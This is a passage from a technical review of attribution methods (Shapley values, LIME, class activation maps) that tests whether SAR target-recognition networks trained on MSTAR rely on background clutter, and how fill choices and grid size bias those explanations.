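Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, regions with the same effect in every combination get equal values, a region that never changes the output gets zero, and when two games are added together, each region's value is the sum of its values in the two games. These conditions make the division fair in a defined sense, but they do not guarantee that it describes how the network works.

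For all three toy networks from the previous section, the Shapley value splits the tank score of 8 into 4 for the turret echo and 4 for the dark ground, whether the network adds the two cues, needs either one or needs both.

### Measuring how regions combine

An interaction value can separate these networks. For regions i and j, it averages the quantity

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

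over the sets S of other regions, with the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! for each. For three regions, this is the plain average of two cases, one with the remaining region hidden and one with it visible. A positive result means that the two regions achieve more together than separately. A negative one means that they partly duplicate each other.

For the toy networks, the interaction is 0 when the cues add, −8 when either cue is enough and +8 when both are necessary. The same calculation on Belloni's accuracies gives 36 points for target and clutter, 16 for shadow and clutter, and 11 for target and shadow. The large first value measures how much that network depended on having target and clutter together.

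### Eight networks on MSTAR

Li and colleagues calculated both quantities for eight networks on MSTAR. A-ConvNet, AM-CNN and MVGGNet come from the SAR literature, and the other five are general image networks. To divide the class score among target, shadow and clutter, they used SARbake masks and filled hidden regions with noise.

The total to divide is the score of the intact chip minus the score of a chip made only of noise, and it varies between networks and vehicle types. To compare networks, Li and colleagues therefore report each region's share:

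share(i) = φ(i) / (|φ(T)| + |φ(Sh)| + |φ(C)|).

The absolute values are needed because a Shapley value is negative when replacing the region with noise raises the correct class's score on average. The results below are averages of five runs, with the networks listed in order of size.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy | Target | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 95.7% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% |
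| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 97.2% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 92.8% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 93.1% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 95.8% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 95.8% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 39.4% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 98.0% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 98.2% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% |

The clutter's share of the class score ranges from 27% to 50% across the eight networks, although their accuracies are all between 93% and 98%. ConvNeXt-Tiny has the highest accuracy and the highest clutter share, but AM-CNN has the lowest clutter share and the third-highest accuracy. Accuracy on the standard test is therefore a poor guide to how much a network uses clutter.

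The shadow has the smallest share in every network, as it did in Belloni's AlexNet, but that share is 20% to 33% here, compared with 15% for Belloni. The different fill probably explains part of this gap, but the networks and the measured output also differ.

In the four largest networks, clutter contributes more to the class score than the target does. Unlike the smaller networks, these four started from weights trained on photographs, but this is unlikely to explain their high clutter shares. Li and colleagues found that starting ConvNeXt-Tiny from such weights reduced its use of clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%. They also note that a network's structure and optimisation affect the clutter share, so the number of parameters is only a rough guide.

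Li and colleagues also tracked A-ConvNet's Shapley values during training. The values grew along with accuracy, but the clutter's share rose early, which they interpret as the network relying on background differences first. The published curve comes from a single run. The other networks developed differently, although clutter kept a substantial share in all of them.

The interactions also grew during training. In seven of the eight networks, the strongest interaction was between target and clutter. It reached 4.48 in A-ConvNet, where the Shapley values of target, clutter and shadow were 7.19, 5.80 and 3.16. In the eighth, MVGGNet, the two interactions involving the shadow were stronger. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks combine clutter differences with information from the vehicle. Noise alone could also produce positive interactions, if a strange patch in one region makes a network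 worse at interpreting the rest of the chip.

### Brightness and texture of the ground

To find out what information the networks get from the clutter, Li and colleagues looked at the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR) of each vehicle type. In the training set, it ranges from 9.3 dB for the BTR70 to 16.7 dB for the ZSU. The types rank in nearly the same order in the test set, where each type's ratio is only 0.1 to 0.7 dB higher.

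Most of this difference comes from the ground. Mean clutter brightness falls from 0.215 around the BTR70 to 0.084 around the ZSU, a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying each type's clutter brightness by its ratio gives an estimate of the vehicle's own brightness, which stays between about 0.48 and 0.66 and shows no similar trend.

If the networks use this cue, equalising the ratio should reduce the clutter's share. Li and colleagues did this by changing the brightness of the clutter in each chip. They drew a new ratio SCR′ at random between 11 and 14 dB and multiplied every clutter pixel by

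α = 10^((SCR − SCR′) / 20).

The target and shadow did not change, so the chip's new ratio is exactly SCR′. For example, a BTR70 chip at 9.3 dB with a randomly drawn SCR′ of 12.3 dB gets α = 0.71, which makes its ground 29% darker. A ZSU chip at 16.7 dB with an SCR′ of 12.7 dB gets α = 1.58, which makes its ground 58% brighter. All clutter pixels in a chip change by the same factor, so the pattern of brighter and darker points stays the same.

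| Network | Clutter share, original | Clutter share, re-weighted | Target–clutter interaction, original | Target–clutter interaction, re-weighted | Test accuracy, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 6.6% | 4.48 | 0.72 | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 11.2% | 3.86 | 1.57 | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 24.2% | 3.05 | 1.13 | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 23.9% | 3.29 | 1.36 | 83.1% |
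| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 22.5% | 4.16 | −0.64 | 90.8% |
| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 36.9% | 3.06 | 2.47 | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.3% | 2.78 | 1.81 | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 45.3% | 2.11 | 1.08 | 95.2% |

The clutter's share of the class score fell in every network, and fell most in the two smallest. This is good evidence that A-ConvNet's use of the clutter had depended mainly on its brightness. Test accuracy also fell, by 3 to 15 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a larger difference between training and test clutter after the re-weighting.

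The three largest networks barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that these networks use the texture of the ground, which the re-weighting leaves intact, and that networks with more parameters can memorise more of it. Texture is the most obvious remaining cue, but they did not manipulate it directly. Multipath echoes and parts of the vehicle outside an inaccurate mask would also remain after a change in brightness. However, Shaya's frame test makes it likely that the ground itself contains usable information.

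After the re-weighting, both interactions involving clutter weakened in all eight networks, while the interaction between target and shadow strengthened in three and weakened in five. Because only the clutter interactions weakened consistently, the results fit a brightness cue, but the mixed results for target and shadow suggest that the re-weighting also changed how the networks use the other regions.

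### A ratio belongs to two regions

A brightness ratio is a property of the target and the clutter together, so any division of it between them is partly a convention. A toy classifier makes this clear. Suppose its score for one vehicle type is simply the SCR,

score = 20 log₁₀ (target brightness / clutter brightness).

A chip has a target brightness of 0.60 and a clutter brightness of 0.15, so the score is 12. To calculate the Shapley values, an analyst replaces hidden regions with a uniform fill of brightness b. The logarithm splits the ratio into separate terms, and the values are

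φ(T) = 20 log₁₀ (0.60 / b) and φ(C) = 20 log₁₀ (b / 0.15).

They always add up to 12, but the division depends entirely on the fill.

| Brightness of the fill | Target | Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 17.5 | −5.5 |
| 0.15 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 12 |

Depending on the fill brightness, the same classifier, looking at the same chip, appears to use only the target, only the clutter or both equally. All three results are calculated correctly, but they measure the effects of different changes to the image. Filling the clutter at 0.15 leaves its average brightness unchanged, while filling it at 0.60 makes it as bright as the vehicle. If the score followed the plain ratio instead of its logarithm, target and clutter would also interact, and even the sign of the interaction would depend on the fill. It would be +1 at a brightness of 0.30 and about −3 at 0.08.

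Li and colleagues find that the target's contribution is negative when A-ConvNet recognises the four vehicle types with the lowest SCR (BTR70, BMP2, BRDM2 and BTR60). The choice of fill may explain this result, which they take as a sign that the network has learned an incorrect representation of these types. Their noise is much dimmer than the vehicles, so replacing a vehicle with noise lowers the chip's SCR and makes it look more like a low-SCR type. In a version of the toy classifier whose score falls as the SCR rises, a fill of 0.08 gives the target a contribution of −17.5 and the clutter +5.5. A network that uses the SCR should therefore give the target a negative value for these types, even though it depends on the vehicle's brightness.

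The diagnosis of a shortcut still holds despite this argument, since the ratio differs between vehicle types mainly because of the ground. But the percentages can't be taken literally, so a clutter share of 36% does not mean that 36% of the decision came from the ground.

Belloni's scores for single vehicle types show a similar but less regular pattern. Assuming the network does not classify a black chip as the type being scored, the target contributes only 2 of the BRDM2's 99 points and the clutter 58. For the ZSU, which has the highest SCR, the target contributes 92 points and the clutter −3. The BTR60 is an exception among the low-SCR types, with 51 points from the target.

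### How stable the shares are

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, ran another Shapley analysis with SARbake masks. They divided a normalised confidence score instead of the raw class score, and cropped their chips to the central 88 by 88 pixels. Three of their six networks also appear in Li's table. The clutter shares are close for AM-CNN (27.8% and 27.1%) and MVGGNet (32.8% and 34.2%), but A-ConvNet's is 24.0% in Peng's study and 35.9% in Li's. A-ConvNet therefore has a smaller clutter share than AM-CNN in Peng's study and a larger one in Li's.

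Peng and colleagues also replaced the clutter in the test chips with black, random noise, or real ground from MSTAR's large scene images, which the same sensor recorded. They measured how many points of accuracy each network lost. In separate tests, they kept the original clutter but made it 3 dB darker or brighter, a factor of about 1.4.

| Network | Clutter share | Loss with black | Loss with noise | Loss with real ground | Loss with darker clutter | Loss with brighter clutter |
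|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 24.0% | 55.5 | 27.7 | 47.6 | 32.1 | 50.8 |
| AM-CNN | 27.8% | 62.4 | 28.0 | 48.9 | 23.8 | 34.6 |
| ResNet18 | 30.4% | 73.4 | 68.0 | 56.7 | 34.8 | 51.0 |
| MVGGNet | 32.8% | 78.2 | 53.4 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 72.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 34.8% | 85.9 | 41.5 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 68.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.0% | 83.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 36.4 | 54.4 |

Filling the clutter with black reduces performance the most in all six networks, by 8 to 19 points more than replacing it with real ground. Random noise reduces performance less than real ground does in five of them. The Shapley value of clutter will therefore tend to differ depending on whether the calculation uses black or noise, and neither fill reproduces the effect of moving the vehicle to another field.

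Still, apart from MobileNetV2, the networks with larger clutter shares lost more accuracy on real ground. MobileNetV2's figure is also the least certain, because its three published values add up to 109%, above the 100% maximum for a probability. The size of the clutter share doesn't indicate the size of the loss, however. A-ConvNet's share is only 24%, yet it lost nearly half its accuracy when the ground changed.

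Peng and colleagues then trained the networks to produce similar internal features for a vehicle whether its clutter is original, black or noisy. The clutter shares fell to between 5% and 9%, and the loss on real ground fell to at most 4.8 points. Brighter clutter still caused errors in some networks. ResNet18 had the lowest clutter share, 4.7%, but lost 17.5 points when the clutter became 3 dB brighter. A small share shows that the network tolerates the fill used to calculate it, but other changes to the ground may still cause errors.

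The masks and the number of regions also affect the shares. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each chip into only a target and a clutter region. They separated the two with CFAR, a detection algorithm that picks out pixels that are bright compared with their surroundings, and used black as the fill. MVGGNet's clutter share was 55.7%, up from 34.2% in the same group's earlier study, while A-ConvNet's was 27.7%, down from 35.9%.

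Since the training data and input sizes also varied, no single change explains these differences. They are much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points for MVGGNet and 2.8 for A-ConvNet. No fixed correction could convert one set of shares into the other, because one network's share rose and the other's fell. The paper calls the Shapley value a rough estimate of the effect of clutter. Comparing networks within the paper's own setup is more informative. ECCNet had a clutter share of 46.7% although it received the smallest crops, 64 by 64 pixels, so cropping closer to the vehicle does not by itself prevent a large clutter share.

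*IRASNet* (2024) introduces a network designed to suppress clutter. It uses SHAP to estimate a Shapley value for each pixel, then compares the absolute values in the target, shadow and clutter areas. The new network had a lower clutter contribution than the methods it was compared with, including when the SCR shifted by 3 dB in either direction. This measure differs from Li's shares because positive and negative values that would cancel out in a regional total add up instead. Small fluctuations across thousands of clutter pixels can therefore look like a substantial contribution.

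All these studies replace hidden pixels with a chosen fill. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, the conditional value function, which averages the network's output over realistic images that share the visible part. That would avoid unnatural chips, but it is a poor choice for detecting shortcuts. In the earlier dataset, where all tanks stand on dark ground, a network might rely only on the turret echo, with a tank score of 8 when the echo is present and 0 when it is absent. If half the chips show tanks, the average score with nothing visible is 4. When only dark ground is visible, the average rises to 8, because every realistic chip with dark ground contains a tank. The ground and the turret then get 2 points each, although the network ignores the ground. With a fixed fill, the ground correctly gets zero.

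### LIME: a linear fit to random masks

Exact Shapley values are practical for three regions but not for many small ones. Thirty segments have more than a billion combinations. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) tests a random sample of combinations and fits a simple model to the results. *LIME-Based Data Selection Method for SAR Images Generation Using GAN* (2022), which applied it to MSTAR, describes the procedure:

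1. Divide the chip into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Switch segments off at random, usually by painting them black, to make many altered chips.
3. Run the network on each altered chip and record its output.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this output from which segments are visible.

The linear model has the form g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME chooses the weights w to minimise

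Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²).

Here f is the network's output, D is the distance between the altered chip and the original, and σ sets how quickly an altered chip's influence declines with D. Segment i supports the predicted class if wᵢ is positive and counts against it if wᵢ is negative.

The distance weighting makes LIME differ from the Shapley value when cues overlap. In the toy networks, the two segments are the turret and the ground. If chips with one segment hidden have a tenth of the intact chip's weight, and the chip with both hidden has a hundredth, each cue gets a LIME weight of about 0.7 in the network where either cue is enough and about 7.3 in the network that needs both. The Shapley value is 4 in both cases. With a small σ, LIME behaves much like hiding one region at a time and can miss redundant cues in the same way.

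If D is the ordinary pixel-by-pixel distance, as is usual for images, painting a bright vehicle black in a SAR image produces a large D, while painting dark ground or shadow black produces a small one. Altered chips that still contain the vehicle are therefore closer to the original and dominate the fit, which mostly measures what the clutter adds when the vehicle is visible.

#### LIME on MSTAR

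Mandeep and Malhi (2020), in *Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images*, reached about 98.78% accuracy on MSTAR and outlined the part of each test image that justified the network's answer. Such an outline helps an operator check a single decision, but it does not show how often or how strongly a network uses the background across the dataset.

In the data selection study's broader check, the positive segments of a small network with about 97% accuracy were sometimes on the vehicle and sometimes on bright specks in the background. To collect good examples for training an image generator, the study kept only chips whose positive segments coincided with the vehicle. This left only about a tenth as many chips for the BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70 as for the other types, and the study dropped these three types.

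These are three of the four vehicle types with the lowest SCR in Li's measurements, so the results agree even though the network and the attribution method were different. But both methods replace parts of the chip with a fill much dimmer than a vehicle, so they could share the bias seen with the toy classifier. Black segments over a vehicle also lower the chip's SCR, which could make a low-SCR type seem more likely.

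The same study prefers LIME to class activation maps because LIME's regions cover the vehicle more precisely. Some of that precision comes from the segmentation, which draws borders around bright areas before the network is involved. A neat outline around the vehicle is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, turned LIME's output into a number that an operator can read alongside the classification score. They used it to examine how target features and background correlation affect recognition on MSTAR. They also used it in incremental learning, where a network learns new vehicle types without forgetting the old ones, to choose which old chips to keep for further training. This improved performance, but the number could help select training examples without locating the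 network's evidence exactly.

#### Segment size and random sampling

The size of the segments limits what LIME can distinguish. In a bachelor's thesis using photographs, Keak (2026) shows a 30-segment explanation in which some highlighted segments contain both parts of a dog and the road behind it. On a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, 30 equal segments would have about 546 pixels each, enough to hold an entire vehicle. If a segment includes both the edge of a vehicle and nearby ground, LIME cannot show which of the two the network uses.

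Smaller segments fit the vehicle more closely, but as with patch occlusion, a cue spread over the whole background gives each segment only a tiny weight, which can be overlooked beside a few larger weights on the vehicle. Adding up all the clutter weights would help, but showing only the strongest segments would miss the cue. The grainy texture of radar images may also cause the segmentation to follow random bright points instead of real borders.

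With more segments, LIME also has to estimate more weights from the same number of randomly altered chips. A different random draw then gives different weights, and small ones may change sign. Repeating LIME with several draws would show how much of an explanation is due to chance, but it would not correct errors that recur in every draw, such as those caused by the network's response to black patches. If LIME hides each segment with a probability of one half, about half the segments in a typical altered chip are black. Jain and colleagues saw predictions for photographs become largely unrelated to the subject with only a quarter blacked out.

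Agarwal (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers*, compared ordinary versions of such methods with versions that fill the gaps using an inpainting model. On photographs, inpainting generally made the explanations less sensitive to the methods' settings. For the sliding-patch method, however, two measures of similarity between explanations improved but the rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.32. LIME was also more stable without inpainting on many images of birds and medium-sized objects.

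## Class activation maps on SAR images

Masking, Shapley values and LIME all test a network on altered chips, so their results depend on the fill. A class activation map (CAM) needs only the intact chip. It is a coarse heatmap calculated from the feature maps the network produces when it classifies that chip. Two groups of radar researchers used CAMs on MSTAR and reached opposite conclusions. One found that a network relied on clutter for most vehicle types, and the other found that clutter played no role.

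### From feature maps to a heatmap

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed the original method for networks with a simple ending. The last convolutional layer produces several feature maps, each with Z cells. Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in cell (i, j). The network averages each map over all its cells, a step called global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a weight wₖ that it has learned for the class, and adds the results:

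score = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score is also

score = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), with M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

The grid M is the class activation map. Suppose one feature map responds to bright points and has a weight of 3 for "tank", while another responds to coarse grass and has a weight of 1. A cell with values of 2 and 0 in these maps gets 6 in M, and a cell with values of 0 and 4 gets 4. The average of all cells in M is the class score, apart from a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and displays it in colour.

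AlexNet and VGG16, two networks common in SAR work, end instead in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers and retrained the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The map then describes the rebuilt network, not the original.

Grad-CAM removes the need to rebuild. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the weights from gradients. The gradient for a cell is the rate at which the class score changes when the value in that cell rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map and uses the result as the map's weight:

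αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂score/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

The second formula sets negative cells to zero, so evidence against the class disappears from the heatmap. Most software also rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, which gives every map that isn't empty a bright spot, even if the evidence for the class is weak everywhere.

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as a compromise between semantic and spatial information. Its features relate more closely to whole objects than those of earlier layers, and they keep the spatial information that fully connected layers lose. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on three remote sensing datasets, reports that Grad-CAM performs poorly when an image has several labels. Chips with a single vehicle avoid that particular problem.

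### One cell is about as large as a vehicle

VGG16 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, which shrinks them by a factor of 32. A standard ResNet shrinks them by the same factor. A 128-pixel chip in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore ends up as a grid of 4 by 4 cells, each corresponding to 32 by 32 pixels.

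MSTAR's resolution is 0.3 metres, and radar images usually have pixels spaced somewhat closer together than their resolution. A 32-pixel cell would span 9.6 metres at a pixel spacing of 0.3 metres, or 6.4 metres at 0.2 metres. MSTAR vehicles are 6 to 10 metres long, so under either assumption a cell is roughly as long as a vehicle and much wider.

The vehicle's position makes the problem worse, because the vehicle sits at the centre of the chip, where four cells of a 4-by-4 grid meet. A vehicle of 7 by 3 metres covers about 525 pixels at a spacing of 0.2 metres, while the four central cells cover 4,096. Even if a network used only the vehicle and the map marked only these four cells, about 87% of the marked area would be shadow and ground. Enlarging the map hides this, because interpolation turns the four squares into a smooth blob that looks precise.

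Class activation maps locate objects better on a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, which enlarged its map from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. The share of photographs in which none of the network's five best guesses had both the right class and the right location fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the rebuilt network classified slightly worse. A SAR network that shrinks each side of a chip only 16-fold would have a map of 8 by 8 cells, each about 3 to 5 metres wide. Such a map could separate the front of a long vehicle from the rear but would still blur the vehicle's edge.

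Smaller cells do not fully solve the problem, because a cell responds to more of the chip than the square it covers. Each convolution and each halving of the resolution widens the area that can influence a cell. By the end of VGG16's convolutional part, this area is 212 pixels wide, which is wider than the chip. The value of a cell over the vehicle may therefore depend partly on ground several metres away, but the heatmap would still place that evidence on the vehicle.

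### What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM can also mark cells that contribute nothing. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this to the averaging step. In the smallest example, a network takes one feature map with two cells and multiplies each cell by a separate weight.

| | First cell | Second cell |
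|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the class score | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |

If a network's only feature map has two cells with equal positive activations, and the gradients of the class score are 2 for the first cell and 0 for the second, the whole score comes from the first cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 1 and multiplies both cells by it, so both look equally important. Gradients of 3 and −1 give the same heatmap, even though the second cell now lowers the score. With gradients of 1 and −3, the weight is −1. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap is empty even though the first cell supports the class.

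HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose instead, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂score/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j).

Whether the fault can occur depends on the layers after the last convolutional layer. If these are global average pooling and a single fully connected layer, as in standard ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet models, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give identical maps for the last convolutional layer. In a network with one fully connected layer but no pooling, Grad-CAM can be wrong, while HiResCAM gives the exact contributions. AlexNet and VGG16 have several fully connected layers, and neither method is guaranteed to be correct for them.

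This fault could easily matter on MSTAR. Because the vehicle is always near the centre, a network without pooling can learn to use bright points there and ignore those at the edge of the chip. Grad-CAM would mark bright points in both places. Random shifts during training should weaken this dependence on position.

Draelos and Carin tested both methods on photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's heatmaps differed from the actual contributions for all 20 object classes in both networks. But crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of heatmaps judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects. They looked more convincing despite being less accurate, because they spread from the part that the network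 used to the rest of the object.

HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to the cells of the last feature maps, so it does not show which pixels produced the values in those cells. The method also measures each contribution against a value of zero in the feature map. This avoids having to choose a fill colour, but zero does not necessarily correspond to empty ground in the chip.

### Opposite findings on MSTAR

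In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing published *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*. According to Shaya's summary, they applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Using segmentation masks, they also measured 97.2% accuracy on target-only input, compared with the 77.0% on shadow-only input mentioned earlier.

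Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to examine a network trained on MSTAR and came to the opposite view. They state in their abstract that the network classifies only by target information and that clutter "plays no role in it". They present this as a correction of earlier work that had found classification based solely on clutter.

The 97.2% for target-only input, like Shaya's result for the central square, measures what the region contains, not what a network trained on whole chips uses, so it does not resolve the disagreement. The abstract and Shaya's summary omit the training details needed to explain why the results differ, but other studies suggest several possible causes.

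#### Different networks and training

The simplest explanation is that the two networks differed. Heatmaps can vary between networks of similar accuracy, as the clutter shares did in Li's study. Cui and colleagues trained three networks on MSTAR and applied the same mapping method to each. The maps of VGG16 and a small network the team designed centred on the vehicle, while those of ResNet18 also covered the shadow and the surrounding ground. The three networks' accuracies were 95.6%, 98.3% and 96.3%, respectively.

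*Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) compared a plain ResNet-18 with versions that contained attention modules, small added layers that strengthen some features and weaken others. In four sample chips, the plain network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted parts of the vehicle or areas beside it. With the modules, the maps covered the whole vehicle and a little of the ground. The modules raised average accuracy by at most 0.4 points, from 97.3% to 97.7%. Two networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different maps, but four chips judged by eye are weak evidence of how often this happens.

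Training also changes the maps of a single network design. In *Visualization of Deep Transfer Learning in SAR Imagery*, Taufique, Nagananda and Savakis (2021) trained a small network to find ships in ordinary satellite photographs, then trained it further on radar images, which raised its accuracy on them from 49% to 93%. In the examples they show, the Grad-CAM maps moved from the surroundings to the ship. Belloni's occlusion maps for MSTAR also changed when the training left out random shifts.

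#### Cropping and the size of the grid

Preprocessing can change both the network, as contrast enhancement did in Li's study, and the heatmap. A tight crop removes clutter that the network could otherwise learn from, but leaves less room for the heatmap to miss the vehicle. If a network shrinks a 64-pixel crop by a factor of 32, the heatmap has only 2 by 2 cells, all touching the vehicle at the centre, so any heatmap would appear to lie at least partly on the target. If the researcher first enlarges a 128-pixel chip to 224 pixels, the same network produces 7 by 7 cells, each about 18 original pixels wide.

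#### The choice of layer and method

The highlighted areas depend on both the layer and the method. In Cui's three networks, they were scattered in the early layers and more concentrated in deeper ones. For VGG16's last two pooling layers, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM highlighted the edges of the chip and the background, while Cui's method highlighted areas close to the vehicle. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted one. Score-CAM masks the input with each feature map and weights the map by the network's response.

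These differences can change how a reader interprets a single chip. For one MSTAR chip and Cui's small network, Grad-CAM++ highlighted the lower middle part of the vehicle, Score-CAM highlighted that part and some of the shadow, and Cui's method highlighted the whole vehicle and the shadow. A reader would get three different answers about whether the same network used the shadow.

#### Reading maps by eye

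A spread-out cue is easy to overlook in a heatmap. In a network with global average pooling, the map gives the exact contribution of each cell to the class score. Suppose the four central cells, which cover the vehicle, contribute 1 each and the twelve outer cells contribute 0.5 each. The outer cells contribute 6 of the total of 10, but each is only half as bright as a central cell. If the researcher displays only values above 80% of the maximum, the outer cells disappear and the network appears to use only the vehicle.

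This may be how a map could show no role for clutter even when clutter supplies more than half the score. LIME and SHAP do little to prevent this error, since they too can divide a background cue into many small weights. Maps can also overstate the role of clutter. A map with large cells puts some weight on the ground even if the network uses only the vehicle, which could have inflated Heiligers and Huizing's count of six vehicle types.

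The experiments that change the chips weigh against Panati's conclusion as a general statement about MSTAR. All six ordinarily trained networks in Peng's study lost more than 47 percentage points of accuracy when the clutter was replaced with real ground from elsewhere. Some of that loss may come from visible seams or other effects of the replacement, but a network that ignored clutter should have lost little. Panati's network may be an exception, since Peng and colleagues reduced the clutter's share to below 10% with special training. For ordinarily trained networks, Heiligers and Huizing's finding fits the other evidence better than Panati's does, although the exact number of vehicle types is uncertain.

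### Maps designed for radar images

Heiligers and Huizing interpreted a heatmap that highlighted the ground as evidence of what their network used. Several later papers instead treat such heatmaps as a failure of the mapping method, and try to develop methods whose heatmaps follow the vehicle more closely.

#### Self-Matching CAM

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Matching CAM*, argue that methods developed for photographs either cover too much ground around a SAR target or miss part of it. Their solution is to multiply each feature map by the radar image itself. They shrink the chip and enlarge the feature maps to a common intermediate size, scale both to values between 0 and 1, and multiply them pixel by pixel:

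Âₖ = Aₖ × I.

Here I is the shrunken chip. The final heatmap is Σₖ αₖ Âₖ, enlarged to the size of the chip. The weights αₖ can come from any earlier CAM method. Feng and colleagues mostly used XGrad-CAM, which averages the gradients, giving more weight to cells with high values.

An AlexNet trained on MSTAR chips of 100 by 100 pixels reached 98.52% accuracy. Two tests of its class activation maps selected all pixels with at least 80% of the map's maximum value. One test blacked out these pixels, and the other blacked out everything else. Both measured the relative loss in the probability of the class, averaged over 2,636 chips.

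| Method | Loss with highlighted pixels black | Loss with only highlighted pixels visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 96.5% | 64.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| XGrad-CAM | 96.3% | 57.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 49.2% | 58.1% |
| Score-CAM | 99.8% | 61.3% |
| Self-Matching CAM | 96.8% | 0.2% |

Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM do about as well as Self-Matching CAM in the first test, so the case for the new method depends on the second. A loss of 0.2% would mean that the network can recognize the target from the highlighted pixels alone.

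Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this. Feng and colleagues masked the whole dataset, keeping only the highlighted pixels. The network trained on intact chips could not classify the masked chips, whichever method had produced the masks. If it had kept 99.8% of its confidence in the correct class on the Self-Matching chips, it should have classified nearly all of them correctly.

The averaging method could explain the discrepancy. The formula treats gains as negative losses, so a chip whose probability rises from 1% to 90% counts as a loss of −8,900%. A few such chips could cancel out large losses on many others. Feng and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They suggest that the original network had learned "coincident" information unrelated to the target, much as a program might tell men from women by the colour of their clothes if the two groups wore different colours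 in the dataset.

That explanation fits Belloni's AlexNet, which reached only 34% on the target alone. But it also casts doubt on the heatmaps, because if the network depended on something other than the target, a map that marks almost only the target omits part of the evidence. Alternatively, the black surroundings may have caused the low score, in which case the experiment is weak evidence for or against the maps.

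A second AlexNet, trained on the Self-Matching chips, scored above 95% on both masked and intact chips. The highlighted pixels therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the vehicles apart. This result agrees with the target-only results of Heiligers and Huizing but does not show that the first network used those pixels in the same way.

Feng and colleagues also produced maps for VGG16 and VGG19. They left out the maps for ResNet50, which reached only 72.84% accuracy, because they considered them less convincing. Those maps would have been a valuable test, since an explanation method is most useful when a network performs badly. A map that highlighted an area beside the vehicle might have correctly shown what a poor network was using.

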